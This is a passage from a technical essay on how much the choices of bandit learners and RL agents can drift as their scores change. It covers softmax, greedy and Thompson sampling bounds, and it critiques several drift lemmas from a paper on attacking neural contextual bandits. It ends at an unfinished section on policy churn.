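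*Optimal Approximation* (Epasto, Mahdian and colleagues, 2020) allows different norms for scores and probabilities. It shows that the softmax's Lipschitz constant is between $1/(2\kappa)$ and $2/\kappa$ when changes in scores are measured in any $\ell_p$ norm and changes in probabilities in the $\ell_1$ norm. For the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the scores, the tanh bound fixes the constant at $1/\kappa$, or $1/(2\kappa)$ if the $\ell_1$ norm is halved.

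### Low temperature

The limit depends only on the ratio $\delta/\kappa$. With $\delta=0.1$, it is 0.05 at temperature $\kappa=1$, 0.46 at 0.1, and almost 1 at 0.01. In a context with two actions, the worst case occurs when the action that trailed by $\delta$ comes to lead by $\delta$. At a low temperature, even this small reversal moves nearly all the probability from one action to the other.

Where one action is clearly ahead, cooling instead reduces the change in action probabilities. Suppose one of two actions leads by a score of 1, and its lead shrinks to 0.8. At temperature 1, its probability falls from 0.73 to 0.69, a distance of 0.04. At temperature 0.1, it falls from 0.99995 to 0.9997, a distance of 0.0003. A cool softmax policy therefore drifts mostly in contexts where the scores are close. As the temperature falls, the worst-case drift over contexts rises, though the average drift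 can fall.

Epasto and colleagues show that a developer has limited scope to find a less sensitive rule that still picks good actions. They consider rules whose chosen action scores, on average, within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whatever the scores are. A softmax policy over $K$ actions meets this requirement at temperature $\kappa=\varepsilon/\ln K$. With ten actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the temperature is about 0.043, and a score shift of 0.1 can move the policy by 0.82. Epasto and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has a sensitivity of at least the order of $(\ln K)/\varepsilon$, so none can improve on the softmax by more than a constant factor. Having more actions requires a lower temperature, because the inferior ones together attract more probability, but the sensitivity grows only with the logarithm of $K$.

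### Many steps, and actual language models

A softmax policy cannot start taking an action it never took before. Each probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\delta/\kappa}$, which is 1.22 for $\delta=0.1$ and $\kappa=1$. This rules out Kontorovich's first case, in which the later policy takes a new action. Wu and Xu also bound the KL divergence of a softmax policy, by $\delta^2/2\kappa^2$. Since KL divergence adds up over steps, Pinsker's inequality then limits the distance between trajectories of $H$ steps to

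$$\frac{\delta\sqrt H}{2\kappa},$$

provided that the score shift is at most $\delta$ in every state. Over 20 steps the limit is 0.22. It grows with the square root of the number of steps, where adding up the distances would make it grow in proportion.

Wu and Xu tested the bounds on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model whose weights stayed fixed. They ran it on 500 questions with nine combinations of software and numerical precision. Rounding errors differ between these set-ups, so the same weights produce slightly different scores. Scores become probabilities in the same way whether rounding or learning changed them. The bound guarantees that a small score shift causes only a small drift, and none of their 7,000 comparisons broke it. However, the average total variation distance was only about 7% of the average limit, because $\delta$ is the largest change among 152,064 tokens and most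 of the probability is on a few of them. A large score shift is therefore weak evidence of a large drift.

The distances also varied widely between questions. In the set-up with the largest rounding errors, the average distance from the high-precision reference was 0.07, but the distance on one question was 0.93.

### Greedy policies

A greedy policy changes its choice in a context only if another action's score overtakes the highest score. If no score changes by more than $\delta$, the leading action's margin over the runner-up shrinks by at most $2\delta$, which happens when the leader's score falls by $\delta$ and the runner-up's rises by $\delta$. So the choice stays the same if the margin is more than $2\delta$, and otherwise it might change.

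Where scores vary continuously with the context, the top two actions have equal scores at the boundary between two recommendations, so any shift that favours one of them changes the recommendation in some nearby contexts. The worst-case drift can therefore be 1 however small $\delta$ is, and no bound proportional to $\delta$ can hold for such a learner.

This undermines Telikani and Gandomi's bounds for three of their five learners. All three are upper-confidence-bound methods, which normally take the action with the highest score, as UCB1 does. *Neural Contextual Bandits with UCB-based Exploration* (Zhou, Li and Gu, 2019) introduced one of them, NeuralUCB, which estimates rewards with a neural network and plays the action with the highest score. Telikani and Gandomi treat NeuralUCB as a softmax policy when they bound its drift, although their proof of when an attack succeeds has the victim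 take the highest-scoring action. A softmax does describe the attacker's *surrogate*, a model of the victim fitted to its choices, and the bounds would hold for a victim that chose by softmax. They also list another of the five learners, RobustBandit, as greedy, but a later lemma defines its policy as a softmax of accumulated reward estimates.

### How many contexts can switch?

If no score shifts by more than $\delta$, a greedy learner's average drift, the share of contexts in which its choice changes, is at most the share in which its top two scores lie within $2\delta$ of each other. If the gap between those scores is spread uniformly between 0 and 0.5, a shift of 0.01 can change the choice in at most $0.02/0.5=4\%$ of contexts.

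Theorists describe how common close calls are with a *margin condition*. Jiang and Ma (2025), in *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits*, state it for two actions. If $g(x)$ is the gap between their expected rewards in context $x$, then for all small enough $u$,

$$\Pr\big(0<g(x)\le u\big)\le C\,u^{\alpha}.$$

The condition comes from classification theory, where examples near the boundary between two classes are hard to classify. At $\alpha=0$ it imposes no restriction, and a larger $\alpha$ allows fewer examples near the boundary. In bandits, researchers usually use it to prove that learners lose less reward. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) explains that regret can fall faster when fewer contexts have nearly equal best and second-best actions.

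If the learner's scores satisfy the same condition and are never exactly tied, it also bounds drift:

$$\text{average drift}\le C\,(2\delta)^{\alpha}.$$

The uniform example has $\alpha=1$ and $C=2$. If the gaps still range from 0 to 0.5 but the share below $u$ is $(u/0.5)^\alpha$, then with $\delta=0.01$ the limit is 0.16% of contexts for $\alpha=2$ and 20% for $\alpha=\tfrac12$. The score shift is therefore a poor guide to average drift unless we also know how often the gaps are small.

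If rewards vary smoothly with the context, $\alpha$ can only be so large when the best action differs between contexts, because the best action cannot change without passing through near-ties. Jiang and Ma recall a result for contexts of $d$ numbers and rewards with smoothness $\beta$ (which is 1 if rewards change at most in proportion to the context). Any $\alpha$ above $d/\beta$ means that the gap stays above some constant everywhere. A greedy learner whose scores have the same gaps then cannot switch actions once $2\delta$ is below that constant.

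Jiang and Ma state the condition for true expected rewards, but a learner acts on its scores. If every score is within $e$ of the true expected reward, a score gap of at most $2\delta$ implies a true gap of at most $2\delta+2e$, so the bound becomes $C(2\delta+2e)^\alpha$, plus the share of contexts with exact ties. With $\delta=0.01$ and $e=0.05$, the bound in the uniform example rises from 4% to 24%.

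For upper-confidence-bound learners, $e$ includes the exploration bonus, which tends to produce near-ties between scores. In the earlier UCB1 example, the learner chooses an action that has averaged 0.4 over one that has averaged 0.6 because it has tried the 0.4 action less often. Each further try shrinks that action's bonus, and after about 53 more tries, if its average stays the same, the two scores are level. From then on, small changes can switch the choice back and forth, even though the true gap between the actions may be 0.2.

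Exact ties need separate treatment because the margin condition doesn't cover them. They add no regret, since both actions are equally good, but they can still lead to drift. If two films are equally good for 30% of users, a greedy recommender might switch between them for all of those users without violating the condition.

In Wu and Xu's experiment, switches were concentrated on questions where the top two tokens had close scores. They compared the language model's top-scoring token in each set-up with its choice in the high-precision reference. In the five set-ups with the smallest rounding errors, the top token switched on 8% to 23% of the 39 questions where the lead was below 0.25, depending on the set-up, and on none of the other 461. When they rounded the weights to eight bits, the largest change in score averaged 0.97, so the $2\delta$ rule would typically allow a switch at any lead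 below about 1.9. But the top token switched on only 4.4% of all questions, and on none of the 376 with a lead of 1 or more. The rule identifies where switches can occur, but it can greatly overstate how many there will be.

### Thompson sampling

In Thompson sampling, the learner's uncertainty sets how sensitive its choices are. Suppose there are two actions, and the learner's beliefs about their values are independent normal distributions with means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$. The difference between the two draws is also normal, with mean $m_1-m_2$ and standard deviation $s=\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}$. The learner takes action 1 when the difference is positive, which has probability

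$$\pi(1)=\Phi\!\Big(\frac{m_1-m_2}{s}\Big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$.

Treat the means as the scores, and let each change by at most $\delta$ while the uncertainty stays the same. The difference in means then changes by at most $2\delta$. Because $\Phi$ is steepest at zero, the largest effect comes from a deficit of $\delta$ that turns into a lead of $\delta$:

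$$\mathrm{TV}\le 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\delta}{s}\Big)-1\le 0.8\,\frac{\delta}{s}.$$

When $\delta=0.01$ and both beliefs have standard deviation 0.1, the policy can drift by up to 0.06. The same change in the means can move the policy by 0.52 if both standard deviations have shrunk to 0.01, and by almost 1 if they have shrunk to 0.001. With two actions, Thompson sampling therefore behaves much like a softmax policy whose temperature falls as the learner gathers evidence. More data will usually make the means move less, but a change of a given size can then move the policy further.

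For $K$ actions with equal standard deviation $\sigma$, a simple bound follows from comparing the whole sets of draws. Taking the highest draw cannot make two sets of draws easier to tell apart, so the policies differ by no more than the distributions of the draws do. This gives

$$\mathrm{TV}\le 2\,\Phi\!\Big(\frac{\delta\sqrt K}{2\sigma}\Big)-1,$$

which agrees with the earlier formula for two actions. With ten actions, $\sigma=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the limit is 0.13. *Meta-Thompson Sampling* (2021) contains a related result for two Thompson samplers whose initial beliefs have means at most $\varepsilon$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma_0$. The main term in its bound on the difference in their rewards over $n$ rounds grows with $Kn^2\varepsilon/\sigma_0$. There too, what counts is the size of the shift relative to the uncertainty.

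Telikani and Gandomi first get this relation right and then reverse it. Midway through their proof for NeuralTS, a Thompson sampler built on a neural network, they divide the change in the means by the smallest standard deviation, and they correctly observe that wide beliefs make the choice less sensitive to small changes in the means. But their final bound *multiplies* by the largest standard deviation, so for a given window and starting round it shrinks as the learner becomes more certain. In the two-action example, reducing both standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.01 would cut their bound by a factor of ten but raise the largest possible drift from 0.06 to 0.52.

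The policy can also drift when the uncertainty changes but the means don't. If $s$ halves, which takes roughly four times as much data on both actions, the argument of $\Phi$ doubles. The largest drift this can cause is 0.16, when the leader's probability rises from 0.75 to 0.91. Because the probability depends on the size of the lead relative to the uncertainty, halving the uncertainty from 0.002 to 0.001 can change the policy as much as halving it from 0.2 to 0.1.

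When one action is clearly better, its lead eventually becomes large relative to $s$ and the choice settles. When two actions are equally good, the estimated lead is only sampling error, which tends to shrink along with $s$, so their ratio need not settle. *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) reports simulations of both cases, with 10,000 runs of 10,000 rounds each. The number of times the learner took each action became predictable when the true means differed by 1, but continued to vary from run to run when they were equal.

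## How the speed of convergence sets the drift

For a softmax policy, the score shift $\delta$ limits the drift, and $\delta$ depends on how much the learner's estimates change between rounds $t$ and $t+\tau$. The simplest estimate is the average of all the rewards an action has brought so far, which becomes harder to change as the number of rewards grows.

### A running average

Suppose the recommender has shown one film $t$ times, with average reward $m_t$, and shows it $\tau$ more times, with average reward $q$. The new overall average is

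$$m_{t+\tau}=\frac{t\,m_t+\tau q}{t+\tau},\qquad\text{so}\qquad m_{t+\tau}-m_t=\frac{\tau}{t+\tau}\,(q-m_t).$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, so do both averages, and the estimate changes by at most $\tau/(t+\tau)$. For a window of $\tau=100$ rounds, this limit is 0.5 at $t=100$ and 0.02 at $t=4{,}900$. The change reaches the limit only if every old reward was 0 and every new one is 1, or the reverse.

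Ordinary rewards move it much less. If they are independent, with the same mean and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $q$ has variance $\sigma^2/\tau$ and $m_t$ has variance $\sigma^2/t$. Their difference has variance $\sigma^2(t+\tau)/(t\tau)$. Multiplying its standard deviation by $\tau/(t+\tau)$ gives the typical change in the estimate:

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{t(t+\tau)}}.$$

With $\sigma=0.5$, the largest value possible for rewards between 0 and 1, the typical change over the next 100 rounds is 0.035 starting from $t=100$ and 0.001 starting from $t=4{,}900$.

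For windows much shorter than $t$, the formula is close to $\sigma\sqrt\tau/t$, so doubling the learner's data halves the typical change. For very long windows, it approaches $\sigma/\sqrt t$, the typical error of the estimate at round $t$, so the estimate will typically move no further than that however long the attacker waits. At $t=4{,}900$ this limit is 0.007.

The typical change in a single round is about $\sigma/t$, and from round 100 to round 5,000 these changes add up to about 2. The typical net change over the same period is 0.05, because most of the small changes cancel. For this kind of learner, summing the drift over short windows with the triangle inequality therefore gives a very loose bound on the drift over a long one.

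### Counting tries instead of rounds

An action's average moves only when the learner tries that action. If the learner has tried it $n$ times and tries it $m$ more times during the window, $n$ and $m$ replace $t$ and $\tau$ in the formulas. A recommender that divides its rounds equally among ten films has shown each one 490 times by round 4,900 and shows it 10 more times in the next 100 rounds. Each film's average then typically changes by 0.003, about three times as much as if a single film were shown in every round. If a film has been shown only 10 times and is then shown in all of the next 100 rounds, its average typically moves by 0.15, however long the recommender has been running.

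Successful learners try some actions far more often than others. Ding, Hsieh and Sharpnack (2021) note in *Robust Stochastic Linear Contextual Bandits Under Adversarial Attacks* that the best algorithms eventually stop choosing inferior actions. One of their examples is LinUCB, an upper-confidence-bound learner for rewards that are linear in the context. UCB1 still chooses inferior actions occasionally, because its bonus for a neglected action slowly grows.

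Suppose two actions have true means that differ by 0.2, and their observed averages equal those means. UCB1 keeps the two scores roughly level, so the inferior action's bonus has to exceed the leader's by 0.2. At round 5,000, the inferior action has had about 250 tries and has a bonus of 0.26, while the leader has had about 4,750 tries and has a bonus of 0.06. In a window of 100 rounds, the inferior action gets only one or two more tries. Its bonus never falls much below 0.2, however long the run lasts.

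### The bounds for five learners

Telikani and Gandomi derive drift bounds for the five learners they attack: NeuralUCB, NeuralTS, NeuralLinUCB, R-NeuralUCB, and Ding and colleagues' RobustBandit. NeuralLinUCB explores only through the last layer of its neural network. R-NeuralUCB adds trust weights that reduce the influence of suspicious observations. Qi, Ban and colleagues explain in *Robust Neural Contextual Bandit against Adversarial Corruptions* why neural bandits need some protection of this kind against corrupted rewards.

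| Learner | Stated drift over $\tau$ rounds from round $t$ | Label | Rate at $t=4{,}900$, $\tau=100$, $T=5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralUCB | $\sqrt{\tau/t}$ | sublinear | 0.14 |
| R-NeuralUCB | $\sqrt{\tau/t}$ | sublinear | 0.14 |
| NeuralLinUCB | $\tau/t$ | faster | 0.02 |
| NeuralTS | $\sqrt{\tau/t}\cdot K\sigma_{\text{post}}$ | sublinear | $0.14\,K\sigma_{\text{post}}$ |
| RobustBandit | $\tau/\sqrt T$ | linear | 1.4 |

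Here $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ is the largest standard deviation among the learner's beliefs about the actions. Each rate also has a constant factor that depends on the number of actions and how strongly the learner explores. The last column sets these constants to 1, so its values illustrate the rates rather than estimate actual drift.

### A small error does not imply small steps

The arguments for NeuralUCB, R-NeuralUCB and NeuralTS start from the premise that every reward estimate is within $C/\sqrt t$ of the true expected reward, for some constant $C$. Two estimates made at rounds $t$ and $t+\tau$ can then differ by at most

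$$\frac{C}{\sqrt t}+\frac{C}{\sqrt{t+\tau}}.$$

Telikani and Gandomi correctly write down this sum in their proof for R-NeuralUCB. In the next step, which they introduce with "more precisely", they replace it with the difference $1/\sqrt t-1/\sqrt{t+\tau}$, which is at most $\tau/(2t^{3/2})$. That difference is the change in the bound on the error. The estimate itself can change by more, because it can be too high at one time and too low at the other.

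For a counterexample, let the true expected reward be $h^*$ and the estimate be

$$\hat h_t=h^*+\frac{(-1)^t}{\sqrt t}.$$

The error is exactly $1/\sqrt t$ at every round, which satisfies the premise, but the estimate jumps to the other side of $h^*$ each round. Between rounds 4,900 and 4,901 it changes by 0.029, about 20,000 times the limit given by the difference formula.

No sensible learner alternates like this, but a plain running average also breaks the claimed rate. Its typical error is $\sigma/\sqrt t$, which falls by only 0.00007 between rounds 4,900 and 5,000 if $\sigma=0.5$. The estimate typically changes by 0.001 over the same window, 14 times as much. For a window of $\tau$ rounds, this ratio is about $2\sqrt{t/\tau}$, so it grows with $t$.

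The rate $\tau/t^{3/2}$ does hold for a bonus that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, if the learner tries the action in every round. Such a bonus depends only on the number of tries, so it falls steadily and without noise. Its change over an interval is therefore exactly the difference between its values at the start and end.

### What survives for NeuralUCB and R-NeuralUCB

The final bound of $\sqrt{\tau/t}$ follows from the premise despite the faulty step, because it is loose enough to easily absorb the error. Telikani and Gandomi derive $\tau/t^{3/2}$ and then round it up to $\sqrt{\tau/t}$, which is 490 times as large at $t=4{,}900$ and $\tau=100$.

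A direct argument gives a better result. Suppose the estimates are within $C/\sqrt t$ of the truth, and the exploration bonuses lie between 0 and $B/\sqrt t$. Over any window that starts at round $t$, an estimate changes by at most $2C/\sqrt t$ and a bonus by at most $B/\sqrt t$. For a softmax policy, whose drift is at most $\delta/2\kappa$, this gives

$$D_\tau(t)\le\frac{2C+B}{2\kappa\sqrt t}.$$

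The bound no longer depends on the length of the window. With $C=0.5$, $B=1$ and $\kappa=1$, a policy at round 4,900 will never move more than 0.014 from its current position. The stated rate, with the same constant, allows a drift of 0.14 over 100 rounds and gives no bound for windows longer than $t$.

The paper also contains an earlier lemma for R-NeuralUCB, which gets the same $\sqrt{\tau/t}$ rate with a different proof. That proof divides the change in scores by $\exp(-K\lVert Q\rVert_\infty)$, where $\lVert Q\rVert_\infty$ is the largest score in absolute value. With ten actions and scores of at most 1, this multiplies the bound by about 22,000, but the lemma's stated constant omits the factor. A softmax is much less sensitive than this factor implies, so the result holds without it, but the proof as written doesn't establish the result.

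### Does every estimate converge at this rate?

The premise itself is harder to defend. Telikani and Gandomi take the $1/\sqrt t$ rate for R-NeuralUCB from its regret bound and assume the same rate for NeuralUCB. For NeuralUCB, Zhou and colleagues prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows roughly in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so average regret per round falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$. But regret depends only on the actions the learner takes. If the best film has an expected reward of 0.9, a learner can keep estimating 0.3 for a film whose expected reward is 0.1, and the error adds no regret. Low regret therefore doesn't imply accurate estimates for every action in every context.

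The bonuses also don't all shrink as $1/\sqrt t$. In the UCB1 example, the inferior action's bonus stays above 0.2 because the learner works well and seldom tries that action. NeuralUCB's bonus is a measure of uncertainty times a multiplier. In the algorithm of Zhou and colleagues, the multiplier tends to grow as data accumulate, though the drift lemma treats it as a constant.

There is still reason to expect NeuralUCB to settle, because after every round it retrains its network from the same initial weights on all the data so far. Old and new rewards count equally, as in a running average, so a single new reward should matter less and less in contexts where the learner has plenty of data. In unfamiliar contexts, the scores can still change a great deal however long the learner has run, and the supremum in the definition of policy drift includes those contexts.

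NeuralUCB also chooses actions greedily, so even the corrected bound applies only to a softmax version of it. In the greedy version, a small shift in scores can change the chosen action only when the top two scores are close, so the share of such contexts limits the average drift but not the drift in any one context.

### NeuralLinUCB and the rate labelled "faster"

NeuralLinUCB uses a neural network to turn each context and action into a list of features, $\phi$, and estimates the reward as a weighted sum of them, $w^\top\phi$. It updates the weights $w$ every round by *ridge regression*, a form of least squares that pulls the weights towards zero. The rest of the network, called the backbone, stays fixed between occasional retrainings.

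While the backbone is fixed, one can calculate the effect of a new observation exactly. If the learner observes features $\phi$ and reward $r$, the weights change by

$$w_{t+1}-w_t=A_{t+1}^{-1}\,\phi\,\big(r-w_t^\top\phi\big),$$

where the matrix $A_t$ records how much data the learner has in each direction of the feature space. The bracket is the error in predicting the new reward. If the data cover every direction, so that the smallest eigenvalue of $A_t$ is at least $ct$ for some constant $c$, then $A_{t+1}^{-1}$ shrinks the update by a factor of order $1/t$. With bounded features and prediction errors, no estimated reward changes by more than the order of $1/t$ in one round, or $\tau/t$ over a window.

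This is the same worst-case rate as for a running average, and it doesn't depend on the faulty step. Under the same condition on the data, the bonus changes by at most on the order of $\tau/t^{3/2}$. So the stated rate of $\tau/t$ is correct for a softmax version of the learner, as long as its data cover every direction and the backbone isn't retrained during the window.

Both conditions matter. Ding and colleagues argue that a similar assumption about diverse contexts rarely holds in bandits, because the learner gets rewards only for the actions it chose, so its data are very lopsided. Suppose the first context with features in a new direction arrives in round 4,900, its feature vector has length 1, and the ridge penalty is also 1. A reward of 1 raises the estimate for that direction from 0 to 0.5, and the measure of uncertainty drops from 1 to 0.71. A constant times $1/t$ cannot bound changes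 this large late in the run.

Retraining the backbone can change all the features at once. Telikani and Gandomi acknowledge an additional jump at each retraining, and in their proof they claim the $\tau/t$ bound only between retrainings, but they omit this restriction from the statement of the lemma and the summary table.

They also label NeuralLinUCB's drift "faster" than that of the other learners, and recommend that attackers retrain their surrogates more often against it. But NeuralLinUCB's rate, $\tau/t$, is smaller than the other learners' rate, $\sqrt{\tau/t}$, whenever the window $\tau$ is shorter than $t$. At $t=4{,}900$ and $\tau=100$ the rates are 0.02 and 0.14, so with equal constants NeuralLinUCB has the tighter bound. The label comes from comparing $\tau/t$ with $\tau/t^{3/2}$, an intermediate rate that is wrong for the reward estimates and isn't used in the other learners'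 final bounds.

### Thompson sampling

The proof for NeuralTS assumes that the means of the learner's beliefs shift by order $\tau/t^{3/2}$ over a window and that their standard deviations are of order $1/\sqrt t$. Dividing the shift by the standard deviation gives $\tau/t$, and the proof's final bound is of order $K^{3/2}\tau/t$.

The final bound is instead $\sqrt{\tau/t}\cdot K\sigma_{\text{post}}$, with a further factor of $K$ in its constant. If $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ falls as $1/\sqrt t$, this is of order $K^2\sqrt\tau/t$. For a fixed number of actions, it is smaller by a factor of order $\sqrt\tau$ than the bound the proof derived. Telikani and Gandomi attribute the improvement to the width of the beliefs, but no step in the derivation introduces the extra factor of $\sigma_{\text{post}}$.

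A simple case shows that the extra factor cannot be right. Suppose two films are equally good and the recommender has shown each one $n$ times. Its belief about each film's mean reward is a normal distribution centred on the average reward so far, with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. It shows film 1 with probability $\Phi(z)$, where $z$ is film 1's lead divided by the uncertainty about that lead. The lead and the uncertainty shrink at the same rate, so $z$ stays of order 1. After $m$ more showings of each film, $z$ typically changes by about $\sqrt{m/n}$, if $m$ is much smaller than $n$.

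With $n=4{,}900$ and $m=100$, $z$ typically changes by 0.14, and the policy moves by about 0.03 on average. With $n=49{,}000$ and $m=1{,}000$ the figures are the same, because the window is the same fraction of the past. But $\sigma_{\text{post}}$ has shrunk by a factor of about three, and the stated bound has shrunk with it. If $n$ and $m$ keep growing in the same ratio, the bound eventually falls below the true drift, whatever its constant factor.

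Without $\sigma_{\text{post}}$, the rate $\sqrt{\tau/t}$ describes this example well, but it doesn't follow from the premise. If we know only that errors are at most $C/\sqrt t$, the means can shift by up to $2C/\sqrt t$ when the standard deviations are also of order $1/\sqrt t$. The ratio of the shift to the standard deviation can then stay constant forever, so the premise doesn't guarantee that the drift shrinks.

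### RobustBandit: 19, 0.3 or 0.18?

In their lemma for RobustBandit, Telikani and Gandomi multiply each action's accumulated reward estimates by a learning rate $\eta=\sqrt{\ln K/T}$, which is 0.021 for $K=10$ and $T=5{,}000$, and take a softmax of the results. If no estimate exceeds 1 in absolute value, a score changes by at most $\eta$ per round and $\eta\tau$ over a window. They multiply this by $K-1$ and obtain

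$$D_\tau\le(K-1)\,\tau\sqrt{\frac{\ln K}{T}}.$$

For a window of 100 rounds, the right-hand side is 19, which is uninformative because total variation distance cannot exceed 1. The paper reports $D_{100}\approx0.18$ for the same setting and calls the drift "moderate". That number matches $9\times0.02$, the bound for a single round with $\eta$ rounded to 0.02, so the paper appears to have omitted the factor of 100. The lemma as stated and the summary table give a third value, about 0.3, because they divide by $\sqrt T$ once more than the proof does.

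If every reward estimate lies between 0 and 1, each score rises by between 0 and $\eta\tau=2.15$ over 100 rounds, so the changes in any two scores differ by at most 2.15. By the tanh bound for softmax policies, the drift is then at most $\tanh(2.15/4)=0.49$.

Even this limit can fail, because bandit learners of this type usually work with reward estimates that can exceed 1. They see a reward only for the action they took, so they divide it by that action's probability to make up for the rounds in which they didn't take it. A reward of 1 from an action with probability 0.05 counts as 20. At $\eta=0.021$, this raises the action's probability from 0.05 to 0.075 in a single round, a drift of 0.025, whereas estimates between 0 and 1 would allow at most 0.005.

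A policy can settle despite the linear growth in $\tau$. Suppose one film has a reward estimate 0.2 higher than each of nine others in every round. The best film's probability rises from 0.1 to 0.89 over the first 1,000 rounds. The drift over 100 rounds is largest around round 510, at 0.11, and stays below 0.001 from round 1,900 onwards. By then the scores are still moving apart at the same rate, but the policy barely changes because the best film already has almost all the probability.

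### The learner that RobustBandit really is

The algorithm of Ding and colleagues instead divides the run into epochs and uses a modified LinUCB within each one, always taking the action with the highest score. It uses exponential weights to choose a guess at the attacker's total budget, not to choose among the items on offer. The guess is picked at the start of each epoch by EXP3, an exponential-weights algorithm for choosing among options whose rewards an adversary may control. The candidate guesses are 0 and the powers of 2 up to a limit. With ten actions and 5,000 rounds, there are 19 candidates. A larger guess gives LinUCB a larger exploration bonus.

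Ding and colleagues restart LinUCB at the end of each epoch, resetting all its reward estimates to zero, so that whatever an attacker achieved in one epoch is lost in the next. Their analysis suggests epochs of the order of $d\sqrt T$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of features and $T$ is the total number of rounds. For 20 features and 5,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 1,400 rounds per epoch, or four epochs.

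The drift of such a learner depends mainly on how long ago it last restarted. A restart replaces scores that reflect 1,400 rounds of learning with scores made up entirely of exploration bonuses, and the new guess at the attacker's budget may change the size of those bonuses too. Since the learner chooses greedily, its policy in a given context can move by 1 from one round to the next, at round 1,400 or at round 4,200. None of the rates in the table includes such jumps. An attacker who relied on a bound that grows slowly with $\tau$ could have an attack that is completely out of date after one round.

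Ding and colleagues also tested a version without restarts, which keeps its estimates and makes a new guess at the budget every round. In their million-round experiments, it lost less reward under attack than the original, but they have no theoretical guarantee for it. Its estimates should settle much like those of ordinary LinUCB. Its policy, averaged over the random guess, is a mixture of at most one greedy policy per candidate budget. This policy can drift if either the estimates or the weights on the guesses change.

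### Constant step sizes

A running average is slow to notice that tastes have changed. If a film's expected reward rises by 0.5 after 4,900 showings, its average has gone up by only about 0.01 after 100 more. Learners that have to keep up with a changing world therefore often use a constant *step size* $\alpha$, and move the estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward:

$$m_{t+1}=m_t+\alpha\,(r_{t+1}-m_t).$$

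A running average follows the same rule with $\alpha=1/(t+1)$. When $\alpha$ is constant, each update multiplies the weight of an old reward by $1-\alpha$. After $\tau$ updates, the old estimate has a weight of $(1-\alpha)^\tau$, so for rewards between 0 and 1 the estimate can change by up to $1-(1-\alpha)^\tau$. With $\alpha=0.01$ and $\tau=100$, this limit is 0.63, regardless of how many updates the learner has already made.

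The typical change does not shrink with age either. Each new reward adds noise with variance $\alpha^2\sigma^2$ to the estimate, while the update multiplies the variance already there by $(1-\alpha)^2$. The two effects balance when the variance $V$ satisfies $V=(1-\alpha)^2V+\alpha^2\sigma^2$, which gives

$$V=\frac{\alpha\,\sigma^2}{2-\alpha}.$$

Estimates $\tau$ updates apart have a correlation of $(1-\alpha)^\tau$, so the typical change between them is

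$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\alpha}{2-\alpha}\Big(1-(1-\alpha)^\tau\Big)}.$$

For $\sigma=0.5$ and a window of 100 updates, the estimate moves by 0.04 with $\alpha=0.01$ and by 0.16 with $\alpha=0.1$. The running average moves by 0.035 over the window that starts at $t=100$, but its movement shrinks as rewards accumulate, while a learner with $\alpha=0.01$ keeps moving by 0.04 per window. By round 4,900, that learner's estimate is moving 40 times as much as the running average.

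How far a change in the estimates moves the policy depends on the choice rule. If one film's score changes by 0.16 and the others stay the same, a softmax policy moves by at most 0.04 at temperature 1, but by up to 0.38 at temperature 0.1. These learners' estimates never converge, even if the users never change, so bounds that assume the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$ do not apply to them.

### A limit on each update

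Some training methods restrict the policy directly by capping the KL divergence between the policies before and after each update. Even with a cap of 0.01, Pinsker's inequality only guarantees that each update moves the policy by at most $\sqrt{0.01/2} \approx 0.0707$ in total variation distance. By the triangle inequality, these bounds add up over successive updates, reaching 0.99 after 14 updates and 1.06 after 15. Total variation distance cannot exceed 1, so from the 15th update on, the summed bound no longer limits the drift.

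One might hope that the summed bound is merely pessimistic, as it was for the running average, where most of the changes cancelled. But a cap on the size of the updates does nothing to make them cancel. For two actions, where one has probability $p$, the KL divergence of a small change $\Delta$ is about $\Delta^2/2p(1-p)$. A cap of 0.01 therefore allows

$$\Delta\approx\sqrt{0.02\,p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.07 at $p=0.5$ and less near 0 or 1. A policy that makes the largest permitted change in the same direction every time can take an action from a probability of 0.01 to 0.99 in about 20 updates. The summed bound runs out after 15, so it isn't far off.

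Such a cap protects better when updates are rare. Fifteen updates take 15 rounds if the recommender updates after every round, but 1,500 if it updates once every 100 rounds. A cap that tightens over time would help much more. With a limit of $0.01/k^2$ on the $k$-th update, the permitted distance falls as $0.07/k$, like the steps of a running average. The summed bound then stays below 1 for about 780,000 updates.

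## Learners whose policies keep changing

Agents that learn with large neural networks may never settle on fixed choices, much like estimates with a constant step size, and their choices can change much faster than their builders expect. Schaul and colleagues were the first to measure this systematically, in agents learning to play Atari games. They call the effect *policy churn* because much of the change brings no improvement.

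The main agents use *Q-learning*. A network estimates the value of every action in every state, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking that action. These values are the scores. The policy is greedy, meaning the agent takes the action with the highest value, except for an occasional random action.

### Nearly a tenth of the choices in one update

One of the agents, DoubleDQN, keeps two copies of its network. The online copy chooses the actions and changes at every update. The target copy supplies the learning targets, and to keep these steady, it stays fixed for 7,500 updates at a time before the agent overwrites it with the online copy. One update after each overwrite, when the copies were exactly one update apart, Schaul and colleagues gave both the same states from the agent's past experience and counted how often their preferred actions differed.

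For a greedy policy, this share is the average drift over one update. Across 15 games, it was about 9% for DoubleDQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent whose network has a memory. R2D2 learns from 2,560 observations per update, while DoubleDQN learns from 32. The two agents also differ in most other design choices, so no single choice is likely to explain the churn.

Schaul and colleagues also asked more than 50 practitioners, including three inventors of the original DQN agent, how many updates it takes for the preferred action to change in 10% of states. The median answer was 1,000, with a range from one to a million. The measured number is about one update. DoubleDQN makes an update every 16 frames, or roughly four times per second of play. Over the ten million updates of a full training run, its preferred action in an average state changes about a million times.

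Churn is highest early in training, but it continues after the agent has learned the game. On Pong, about 5% of preferred actions still changed at each update late in training, when the score had levelled off and the play was arguably perfect. Low churn doesn't show that training succeeded. On Freeway, the two of three runs that collapsed to a score of zero had much less churn than the run that succeeded.

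### Churn over longer windows

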